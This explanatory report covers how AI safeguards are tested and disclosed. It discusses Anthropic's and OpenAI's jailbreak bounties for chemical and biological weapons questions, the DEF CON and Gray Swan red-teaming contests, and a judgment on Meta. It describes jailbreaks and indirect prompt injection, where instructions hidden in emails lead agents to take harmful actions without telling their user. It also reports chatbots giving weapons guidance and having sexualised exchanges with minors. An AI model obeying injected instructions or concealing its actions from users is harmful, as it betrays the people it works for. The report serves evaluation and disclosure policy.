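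The jury's finding concerned what Meta had told young users, or failed to tell them, about the risks of its apps. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that jurors had to count violations by deciding how many people under 18 in the state used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used them if properly informed. The judgment does not list the statements that the jury found misleading. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified about the enforcement reports at the jury trial, but the verdict does not show that the jury thought the figures were false.

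Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal. In a statement that MLex quotes, the company said it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online".

On 6 August, after a second trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found the reports "insufficient to disclose to the public" the risks to young users, and insufficient to correct Meta's misrepresentations. One reason was that hardly anyone would come across them. Meta's home page had no direct link to the section of its website containing them, app users had to go through several menus to reach them, and the sign-up process did not show them.

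The judge also relied on an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports measure Meta's performance against its own ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. That fairly describes the proactive rate, but it goes too far as a criticism of prevalence, because Meta's reviewers check sampled views whether or not its software has flagged anything.

Other evidence in the judgment shows a more serious limitation. Prevalence counts views of forbidden posts, so even a perfect estimate would not include recommendations to contact a child. In 2019 an internal Meta study found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who behaved inappropriately towards children. The following year an employee wrote that a feature suggesting new contacts was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and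 minors. Biedscheid concluded that, for sextortion and grooming, such recommended connections did the most harm.

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and to show users in the state a regular banner linking to its safety information, including the enforcement reports. Meta must also keep its data library open to qualified researchers, and universities will decide who qualifies. The judge refused to appoint an independent monitor because the state had not made clear what the monitor would measure or by what standard. He required Meta to improve its rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse by at least 5% within five years, but the order does not define that rate. If Meta calculates it from the images it already knows about, the rate will have the same weakness as the proactive rate.

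The judgment also addresses Meta's AI chatbots. Meta had argued at length that teenagers kept getting round its safety tools, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid thought a company should expect malicious and mischievous use. He ordered Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors in New Mexico, and to stop adults there from using them to simulate such exchanges with a minor.

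A different New Mexico jury found against Meta on 25 September 2026, in a case mainly about privacy on Facebook. News accounts differ on what the jurors decided about harmful content. Hendricks (2026) reported in *Potential $219 billion penalty* that the jury found wilful violations in all five categories of statement, including hate speech, misinformation and the equal enforcement of Facebook's rules. Schuettler reported that the state failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Both could be right, because the state lost on three of the jury's 34 questions.

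In October the judge in that case, Francis Mathew, set the penalty at $25 billion. He cited 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that, at a hearing earlier that month, Meta had asked him to limit the penalty to $3.45 billion, and its lawyer had argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen, relied on or suffered from the statements. The state's attorney general expects an appeal.

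### What the reports did reveal

Meta deserves some credit for publishing prevalence when it could have tried to impress readers by reporting only the millions of posts it removed. Some of its other figures were also unflattering. Of the content they acted on in late 2021, Facebook found only 59% of the bullying before users reported it, and Instagram found only about 80% of the terrorist propaganda.

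Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide estimate of its *precision*, the share of its removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Publishing the estimate suited Meta, which had announced in January that it would allow more speech and wanted to show that it was making fewer mistakes. The estimate is still useful, but precision doesn't measure how much harmful content a platform misses. A platform that removed 40 of 1,000 hateful messages, and nothing else, would have a precision of 100%.

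Meta also disclosed that the prevalence of nudity and graphic violence had risen that quarter on both platforms, and that bullying had risen on Facebook. It attributed this largely to new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. Meta was candid about this, but its explanation is also a reason to be cautious about every other change in the series, because a change in labelling could just as easily produce a fall.

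All of this was voluntary. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms to publish reports on their moderation and to send a record of each decision to a public database. Meta moved its own reports to a half-yearly schedule in 2026 to fit with the law.

Early studies of the database could draw only limited conclusions from its data. Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), examined 156 million decisions from its first two months and found that TikTok made over 350 times as many per user as X. TikTok might have had more abuse, stricter rules or better detection, and the count alone doesn't show which. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), compared 353 million records from eight platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable part of the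 data was inconsistent, and that X's was the worst.

Requiring platforms to report therefore helped in one way, because outsiders could check a platform's statements against each other and catch contradictions. Both studies cover only the first months, and the European Commission has since prescribed a common template for the reports. The law requires platforms to count their decisions and estimate the error rate of their automated tools, but it doesn't require them to estimate prevalence, the most informative figure in Meta's reports, which Meta still publishes by choice.

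## Bounties for breaking biological and chemical safeguards

Prevalence works for measuring content that does harm by being common, but not for help with chemical or biological weapons, because a chatbot that gave such help only once could contribute to a great many deaths. Companies therefore try to show that this help is very hard to get. Anthropic has offered money to outsiders who can get it since 2024, and OpenAI has done so since 2025. Unlike the Swiss contest, most of these bounties are open only to people the company has chosen, and the company decides what the public hears about them.

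### Two months of invited attacks

Anthropic's bounties test a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list, the "constitution", of what a chatbot may and may not discuss. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They then had an AI model generate many sample conversations from the list and used them to train two classifiers, one that screens requests and one that can stop an answer partway through.

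To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Of 800 applicants, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 took an active part, which meant making at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got answered. An AI grader compared each answer with a checklist of key facts, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as an unprotected model's typical answer. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions.

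No tester found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the attempt, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours. The testers filed 113 reports. Nine passed on more than six questions, but none matched an unprotected model's level of detail on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, nearly all for partial breaks.

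An ordinary chatbot of the time would probably not have done as well. Universal jailbreaks that anyone could copy from the internet already worked on models without classifiers, and none of them were among the attacks that succeeded here. When the researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model that had only its refusal training, and 0.5% succeeded against one with both classifiers. The clean result is therefore decent evidence that the classifiers added a lot of protection.

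The bounty is much weaker evidence about anything a customer could use, because the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A chatbot that refused every request would be useless to customers, yet no one could have broken it in the bounty.

The clean result also depended on a decision about what to count. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that its system had briefly kept sending text after a classifier flagged it. Sharma and colleagues attributed the break to the set-up rather than the classifiers and did not count it. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but someone who wants to know whether a product resists abuse has no reason to care which part failed.

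Other grading decisions probably made the prototype look worse than it was. Sharma and colleagues think that the best reports mostly exploited the grader with answers that scored well but would have been much less useful to somebody making a weapon. An attacker also needed only half of an unprotected model's score to succeed, which is a fairly low bar. However, Anthropic made all these judgements itself, and readers have to take them on trust.

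### A week open to everyone

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public demo in February 2025 in which participants tried to get past the company's safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic updated the web page during the test. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some of the questions. It judged that the other two did not qualify as universal. The company had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

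If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it could have announced that nobody had beaten exactly the same system.

The success may seem to contradict the clean bounty, but the numbers are compatible. By the rule of three, no successes in 4,720 hours is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 in 4,720, or about one every 1,570 hours. Anthropic estimates that participants in the demo spent about 3,700 hours on it and sent more than 300,000 messages. At the highest rate that the bounty allowed, 3,700 hours would produce this many universal jailbreaks:

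3 ÷ 4,720 × 3,700 ≈ 2.4

One universal jailbreak is well below the limit of 2.4, and it stays below if the limit is recalculated at either end of the confidence interval for the bounty's hours, which gives 1.5 or 3.4. If the two systems were equally hard to break and one universal jailbreak was found in the combined 8,420 hours, there would be a 44% chance that it was found during the demo.

These figures depend on whose hours are counted. The 3,700 hours come from the 339 participants who got past at least one question. Anthropic left out everyone else because it wanted to test the system against people with some jailbreaking experience. The 13,960 people who tried the demo spent more than 10,000 hours on it in total. Counting all those hours raises the limit from 2.4 to more than 6.

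They also depend on what counts as a success. Four demo participants got through the eight questions, if we count them whether or not Anthropic considered their methods universal. In the bounty, no report passed on every question. If the demo and the bounty had been equally hard, the chance that all four successes would fall in the demo would be under 4%, which suggests the demo was easier.

The demo may have been easier to break than the bounty system for several reasons. Participants had to get through eight questions, not ten, and an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. The classifiers had probably changed since the bounty too, because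 Anthropic had by then developed a version that raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. The arithmetic therefore shows only that the demo did not contradict the bounty's result, not that the two systems were equally strong.

The bounty's clean result had ruled out little. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, one person would need about nine months of full-time work to find one, which would discourage most people. But the crowd that tried the demo collectively spent that many hours in roughly a day.

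### The successor

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced another invitation-only bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased set of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that bounty closed, Anthropic updated the announcement and moved the testers to Claude Opus 4, but did not say what they had found.

Some of the results probably appeared eight months later in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), which described tests of four successive systems. The earliest of these also guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There were now eight forbidden questions, and an answer still passed if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. The researchers called an attack that passed on more than five questions a "high-risk vulnerability". Testers found 13 of these in the earliest system, four of which passed on all eight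 questions. The testers reported that those four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

This system used the same basic design as the prototype that had survived the first bounty. It probably did worse partly because it refused less than 0.1% of real traffic, while the prototype had refused 44%.

The latest of the four systems guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. It evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. A check on the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, runs on every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, in about 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

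Anthropic's earlier results suggest how often a weaker system would have passed the same test. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the earliest system over 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and an equally weak system would have about a 32% chance of showing none. Even if a strong system were certain to pass, a reader who started out undecided should therefore be only about 76% confident that this one is strong.

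The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is slightly more convincing. At the earliest system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent and testers as equally good in every round. Later testers could earn bigger rewards and could study sample questions and the grading checklists, so these calculations may understate the improvement.

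The strongest reason for caution is in a footnote about an intermediate system that used two classifiers in sequence. In 569,000 bounty queries, nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions comparable to an unprotected model's. Expert attackers working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the system, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty of this kind had therefore failed to show that skilled people could break the system. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, because without it readers would have had far more reason to trust the latest system's clean bounty result.

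### OpenAI's private bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications to attack ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The challenge was to find one prompt that, starting from a fresh chat, would get answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry. The first person to do this would win $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI could also give smaller awards for partial success.

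OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same sums that September but also required that the attack not trigger the product's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the questions to five, dropped the $10,000 prize and accepted only attacks on GPT-5.5 in the Codex Desktop app. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with its new GPT-5.6 models, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

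All four programmes required an application and a non-disclosure agreement. For the first three, OpenAI specified that the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* covers other safety problems but excludes jailbreaks, and it directs people who find them to the private programmes.

OpenAI did not say in any of these announcements whether anyone had won. The announcement of the standing programme would have been a natural place to report on the previous rounds. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published the same day, describes tests by four private red-teaming organisations and by the AI Security Institute, but gives no outcome for the biology bounties.

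The changes in the rules don't show whether anyone won. OpenAI may have halved the number of questions and later doubled the reward because nobody was winning, because people were winning and it wanted more of them to come forward, or because it found it hard to recruit good testers. The agreement makes silence equally likely in each case, so the existence of the bounties is almost no evidence about how well the safeguards work.

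The size of the reward adds little evidence either. If OpenAI's safeguards were weak, the programme might cost it $50,000 each time someone broke them, a trivial sum for a company of its size. A well-publicised defeat would do it far more harm, but the agreement largely removes that risk. OpenAI pays more for other flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the new maximum for exceptional critical findings in the company's ordinary security bounty. The two programmes pay for different kinds of findings, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI cares less about biology, but it does show that the company will pay well over $50,000 for a flaw it badly wants to know about.

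### Who chooses, grades and publishes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the companies control every stage. A researcher has to be accepted onto the programme and sign the agreement. The company then grades the findings against criteria the researcher cannot see, and decides whether anyone else may hear about them. Both know these programmes from experience. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release.

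They quote Anthropic's terms, which forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. A ban on disclosing jailbreaks that have already been fixed is hard to justify as a safety measure, and the authors think such agreements benefit the companies' reputations more than the public. The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model.

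They argue that companies have a motive to play down a successful attack when grading it, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testers. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are and set their own timetable for repairs.

This criticism only partly fits Anthropic's record. Anthropic ruled that a break in its first bounty was not the classifiers' fault, and that two of the four people who beat its demo had not used a universal jailbreak. But it disclosed both decisions, paid all four people, and later published four universal jailbreaks and the experts' success outside the bounty. Still, readers know about these failures only because Anthropic chose to publish them, and they can't tell whether there were others. The criticism fits OpenAI's biology bounties much better.

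People who find a jailbreak outside these programmes have even fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading developers that offer a definite way to report one, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

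### What a company could safely publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy protects people from jailbreaks that still work. OpenAI similarly says in its system card that it left some safeguard details out of the public version because they might help attackers, and that it does not share certain biological scenarios because the scenarios themselves could be dangerous.

A repair doesn't remove all the danger, because a method that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's. Even the news that a universal jailbreak exists could encourage attackers to keep looking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting risks in case the records are used in a lawsuit against it. A company that had to publish every failure might likewise look for fewer of them.

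These are good reasons to keep prompts and answers secret and to delay some announcements, but weak reasons to publish nothing. OpenAI disclosed in the same system card that the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber-attacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. That disclosure is alarming and informative, but it tells an attacker very little about how to create such a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Anthropic already lets people report cyber jailbreaks without signing such an agreement.

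The companies have published very different amounts about the bounties described here:

| Test | Testers | Hours | Paid out | Worst break disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first invited bounty | 183 active | about 4,720 | $95,000 | partial: no report passed on all ten questions |
| Anthropic's public demo | 339 who passed a question; 13,960 in all | about 3,700; over 10,000 in all | $55,000 | one universal jailbreak |
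| Anthropic's latest system, January 2026 | not given | about 1,736 | not given | partial: more than five of eight questions |
| OpenAI's four biology bounties | not given | not given | not given | not given |

The number of hours testers spent matters most when nobody wins the prize. If a company announced that nobody had won after 50 hours of testing, the upper limit under the rule of three would be one universal jailbreak every 17 hours. After 5,000 hours, it would be one every 1,670 hours. The number of testers and a description of their skills would help readers judge how varied the attacks were.

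Payouts are useful because they reveal partial failures. Nobody won Anthropic's top prize, but the company paid out $95,000, which shows that the prototype leaked quite a lot. Published results therefore have to specify how severe the failures were, including the number of questions answered, the level of detail, and the score that counted as a pass.

The time to repair a flaw is the least often reported of these figures. Cunningham and colleagues report how long testers took to find attacks but not how long Anthropic took to fix them, and the demo could not measure repair time because Anthropic deliberately made no repairs. A company could publish this figure with very little risk once the repair was in place, and customers could use it to estimate how long a known jailbreak is likely to keep working.

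### A neutral clearinghouse

Even if the figures improved, they would still come from the company with the most to lose from them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent organisation to collect reports of jailbreaks all year round. It would grade them against a common standard with help from outside specialists, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help researchers publish their findings and pay them from a fund that the companies finance. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were, and how long the repairs took.

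Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Others have suggested a similar center for AI. Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a plan for a Disclosure Coordination Center. It quotes Shayne Longpre, one of the plan's proponents, as saying the center "can't just be a framework on paper".

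In July 2026 Longpre and his colleagues released a working tool, FLARE-AI. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, explain that anyone can use it to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system, and that it is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs to see it. So far only a few organisations have agreed to receive the reports. Reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center, whose experts will review them and, where they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

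FLARE-AI passes reports on, which is a much smaller job than running the full clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave have in mind. That clearinghouse would need specialists who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and it would hold working jailbreaks that criminals and spies would want to steal. The companies would also have to cooperate, and they would pay for the rewards.

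If the clearinghouse worked, companies would no longer control grading and publication, but its statistics could still mislead. A popular model might attract 50 reports and an obscure one only two because far more people had attacked the popular one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's list of figures to publish leaves out the hours people spent looking for flaws. A clearinghouse would struggle to collect those hours, because researchers who try for a month and find nothing have no reason to send in a report. A company that runs a bounty can estimate them from its own usage logs, as Anthropic did.

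## Open competitions to break chatbots and agents

A company that runs its own bounty chooses the attackers, grades their work and decides what to publish. In an open competition, anyone can enter, an outside organiser sets the tasks, and people attack several companies' models, so the results can show which model is hardest to break. But AI companies have helped pay for most of the big competitions and have negotiated some of the terms.

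### DEF CON, 2023

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas, could attack chatbots from eight developers in the Generative Red Team Challenge. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in two and a half days.

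In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recalls that the companies lost interest in the event after ChatGPT came out, because hackers were already embarrassing them in public, and that by January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel it. Support from the White House's science office helped bring the companies back. In the negotiations, the organisers agreed to keep the models anonymous and to wait six months before disclosing what people had found.

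Each visitor got 50 minutes at a laptop, a choice of code-named models, and 21 challenges worth different numbers of points. One was to extract a hidden credit card number, and another was to make the model get a sum wrong. An 11-year-old told CyberScoop that he had broken "probably seven AI". Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 entries. One challenge was to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another, and CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that graders disagreed about whether to accept an entry in which the model had rated doctors as more valuable than people in other jobs.

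The organisers' report came out in early April 2024, almost eight months after the event. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary. The most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary use, which suggests that people could get false or biased answers without meaning to. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched their tone without escalating. The organisers also released the conversations for other researchers to study.

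Neither the report nor the data linked any result to a named product. Soon after the event, CyberScoop reported that comparisons between the companies would probably not be allowed, and quoted Sven Cattell, AI Village's founder, as saying "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like." Even if allowed, a ranking would have been partly unfair, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others complete systems with extra layers of protection.

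The challenge therefore gave the public good evidence that amateurs could break the chatbots of 2023, but none about which chatbots to trust. Companies were publicly listed as participants in an event that the White House had announced, whether their models had resisted nearly every attack or were easy to break. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a better case for the contest as public education, describing it as a great way to teach people why AI needs more robust testing.

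### From single tricks to documented flaws

The 2024 event targeted only OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which is unusually open about how its models work. Entrants had to challenge the *model card*, a document stating what a model should and shouldn't do. In an account published by CSET, its research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer, one of the winners, gives the example of a promise that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. To refute a promise like that, entrants had to show that the model failed more often than the card allowed, so one toxic answer was not enough.

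*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The organisers had made the model card's claims unachievable so that there would be plenty of flaws to find. Their software recorded every prompt and answer, so entrants could not show the judges only the failures.

On the first day of the event, the judges added a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. They stopped paying the $50 by the end of that day because so many people had sent in individual jailbreaks, which are easy to mass-produce. The change frustrated one security engineer, but he or she kept going, won several of the larger awards for systematic flaws, and earned $2,350 in total.

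Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission by showing that OLMo readily gave legal advice and summarised laws that did not exist. The judges made him produce 20 different prompts before they would consider him for the top award. The corrected model card now warns users not to rely on OLMo in place of a qualified professional, but the model itself did not change.

This format is better than the first because the developer has to say in advance what would count as failure. But a company can avoid embarrassment by promising very little, and commercial developers may not even need to do that. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* quotes Cattell's later complaint that documentation of what models are "supposed to even do is fragmented", which he thought made public red teaming of them impossible.

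### 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents

Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh that tests AI models, runs competitions all year on a website called the Arena. From 8 March to 6 April 2025 it held one against *agents*, AI models that can use tools such as databases and online shops. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's 44 scenarios. Each gave an agent a job, simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and contestants tried to make it reveal another patient's records. In another, the agent sold insulin, and contestants tried to make it charge ten times the legal maximum.

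Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model in every scenario. An AI system judged each entry, and staff at the AI Security Institute reviewed the appeals.

Every model broke, so how often each one broke was more useful for choosing between them. Gray Swan (2025) published a table of all 22 models, five of which are shown here. The last column is the number of attempts divided by the number of successes.

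| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning (Anthropic) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% | 68 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% | 41 |
| "Pollux" (name withheld) | 81,544 | 3,087 | 3.79% | 26 |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% | 15 |

A layperson can follow this table, and the models faced the same tasks under the same rules. The best of the 22 models took more than four times as many attempts per break as the worst. But these averages include beginners as well as experts, so they overstate how well every model would resist an expert. The top five entrants each scored 924 different breaks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 44 times 21, they had probably achieved every possible break on all but one of the models.

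The success rates also depend on the denominator, so a company could quote whichever figure suited it. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but Zou and colleagues, who count successes per user session, report an average of 12.7%.

Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models in its table anonymous at the request of the companies that made them. Some models in the contest were not yet on sale, which may explain some of the anonymity. Still, the top eight models are all named, and the seven anonymous ones ranked between ninth and eighteenth. Google DeepMind and Amazon entered models, but neither company is named in the table. The later paper names several of Google's Gemini models, including one on which a single reusable attack worked in 58% of the scenarios.

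### Instructions hidden in an email

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that an agent will read while working for someone else, hoping the agent will obey them. This puts the agent's user at risk, and the user may never notice. In the 2025 contest, these attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

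Gray Swan then ran a three-week competition on indirect attacks alone, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. An attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking an urgent email about a contract as read, without the agent showing any sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

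This time the organisers named every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Attackers broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini in all 37. Even a success rate of one in 200 would not stop an attacker who can send thousands of emails.

The gap between the best and worst models is probably real. Each entrant saw the models under random code names, so nobody could target a particular company, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models that could process them. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an openly available model from Alibaba. The attacks that had originally broken Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen worked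 on Opus.

Every attack in the rerun had already broken some model, so Opus's low figure is strong evidence that it resists attacks. The rerun still makes the best models look somewhat more resistant than they are, because most of the attacks in the collection had first succeeded against weaker models. The ranking of the weaker models is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the worst in the live contest, but Qwen and one of Amazon's models did worse in the rerun.

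None of these figures measures the risk to a customer. The organisers asked companies that put filters around their models by default to switch them off. Attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But a real attacker could work in several steps, and attackers in the contest had only one. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a measure of security in real use. A break in this contest shows that the model was weak, but the product built around it may have had other defences.

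### Who sees the attacks

The public got the scores from both contests but very few of the attacks. In 2025 the companies that co-sponsored the event received all the attacks, and Zou and colleagues kept a selection of 4,700 for private testing. In the later contest, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The researchers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed commercial models. They also released the test scenarios so others can try their own attacks.

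Publishing thousands of working attacks would be dangerous, but keeping them secret means outsiders can't check how varied they were or whether the judges graded them sensibly. Secrecy may also give sponsors an advantage. A company that holds last year's attacks can train its next model to resist them, and that model will look better in the next contest if people bring similar attacks. The training also protects the company's customers, but perhaps only against attacks that somebody has already tried in the Arena.

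Gray Swan now uses attacks from its competitions to test models as they come out. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had public reports on 78 named models by early December 2026. In mid-November it listed a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would break OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the OpenAI model within about 50 tries and the Google model within about 12. Attempts are not independent because attackers learn, which is one reason other testers rank models by what it costs to break them.

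Unlike the 2023 event, the tracker names the products and reports on them while people are still using them. But Gray Swan keeps the test questions private to stop developers from training on them, so readers have to trust its results.

### Who pays the organisers

The companies being tested at DEF CON in 2023 supplied much of what the event needed, although the organisers thanked the White House for its sponsorship. Google lent and configured the laptops, and NVIDIA gave the three winners graphics cards worth $4,500 each. The report on the event included employees of Google and Cohere among its authors, and the companies saw it before publication, although the authors said they had done the analysis independently.

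The AI Security Institute was the main sponsor of Gray Swan's 2025 contest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed to the prize fund of $171,800. The institute and several AI companies also sponsored the indirect injection contest, which Anthropic had proposed. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper in which Anthropic's model came first.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with another contest on indirect injection and its largest prize fund yet, $300,000. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names the sponsors as Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan also tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, and runs private contests for developers whose participants sign non-disclosure agreements. It therefore has mixed motives, because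 it attracts attention and business when models break but depends on the developers for money and access to their models.

The scores themselves would be hard to rig, because entrants did not know whose model they were attacking, and in most scenarios a simple program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The choice of scenarios is easier to influence, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta all helped design those in the indirect injection contest. Helping with the design did not guarantee a good score, since Amazon's model did very badly in the rerun.

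### The charge of "security theater"

*Security theater* means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) applied the phrase to AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, after reviewing six red-teaming exercises, including DEF CON's in 2023. None of the six led a developer to hold back a model. Developers had no common standard for what to disclose, and it was often hard to find out whether they had fixed the problems. All six exercises did, however, reveal harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues thought that red teaming could work well, but objected to its use as an answer to every worry about safety.

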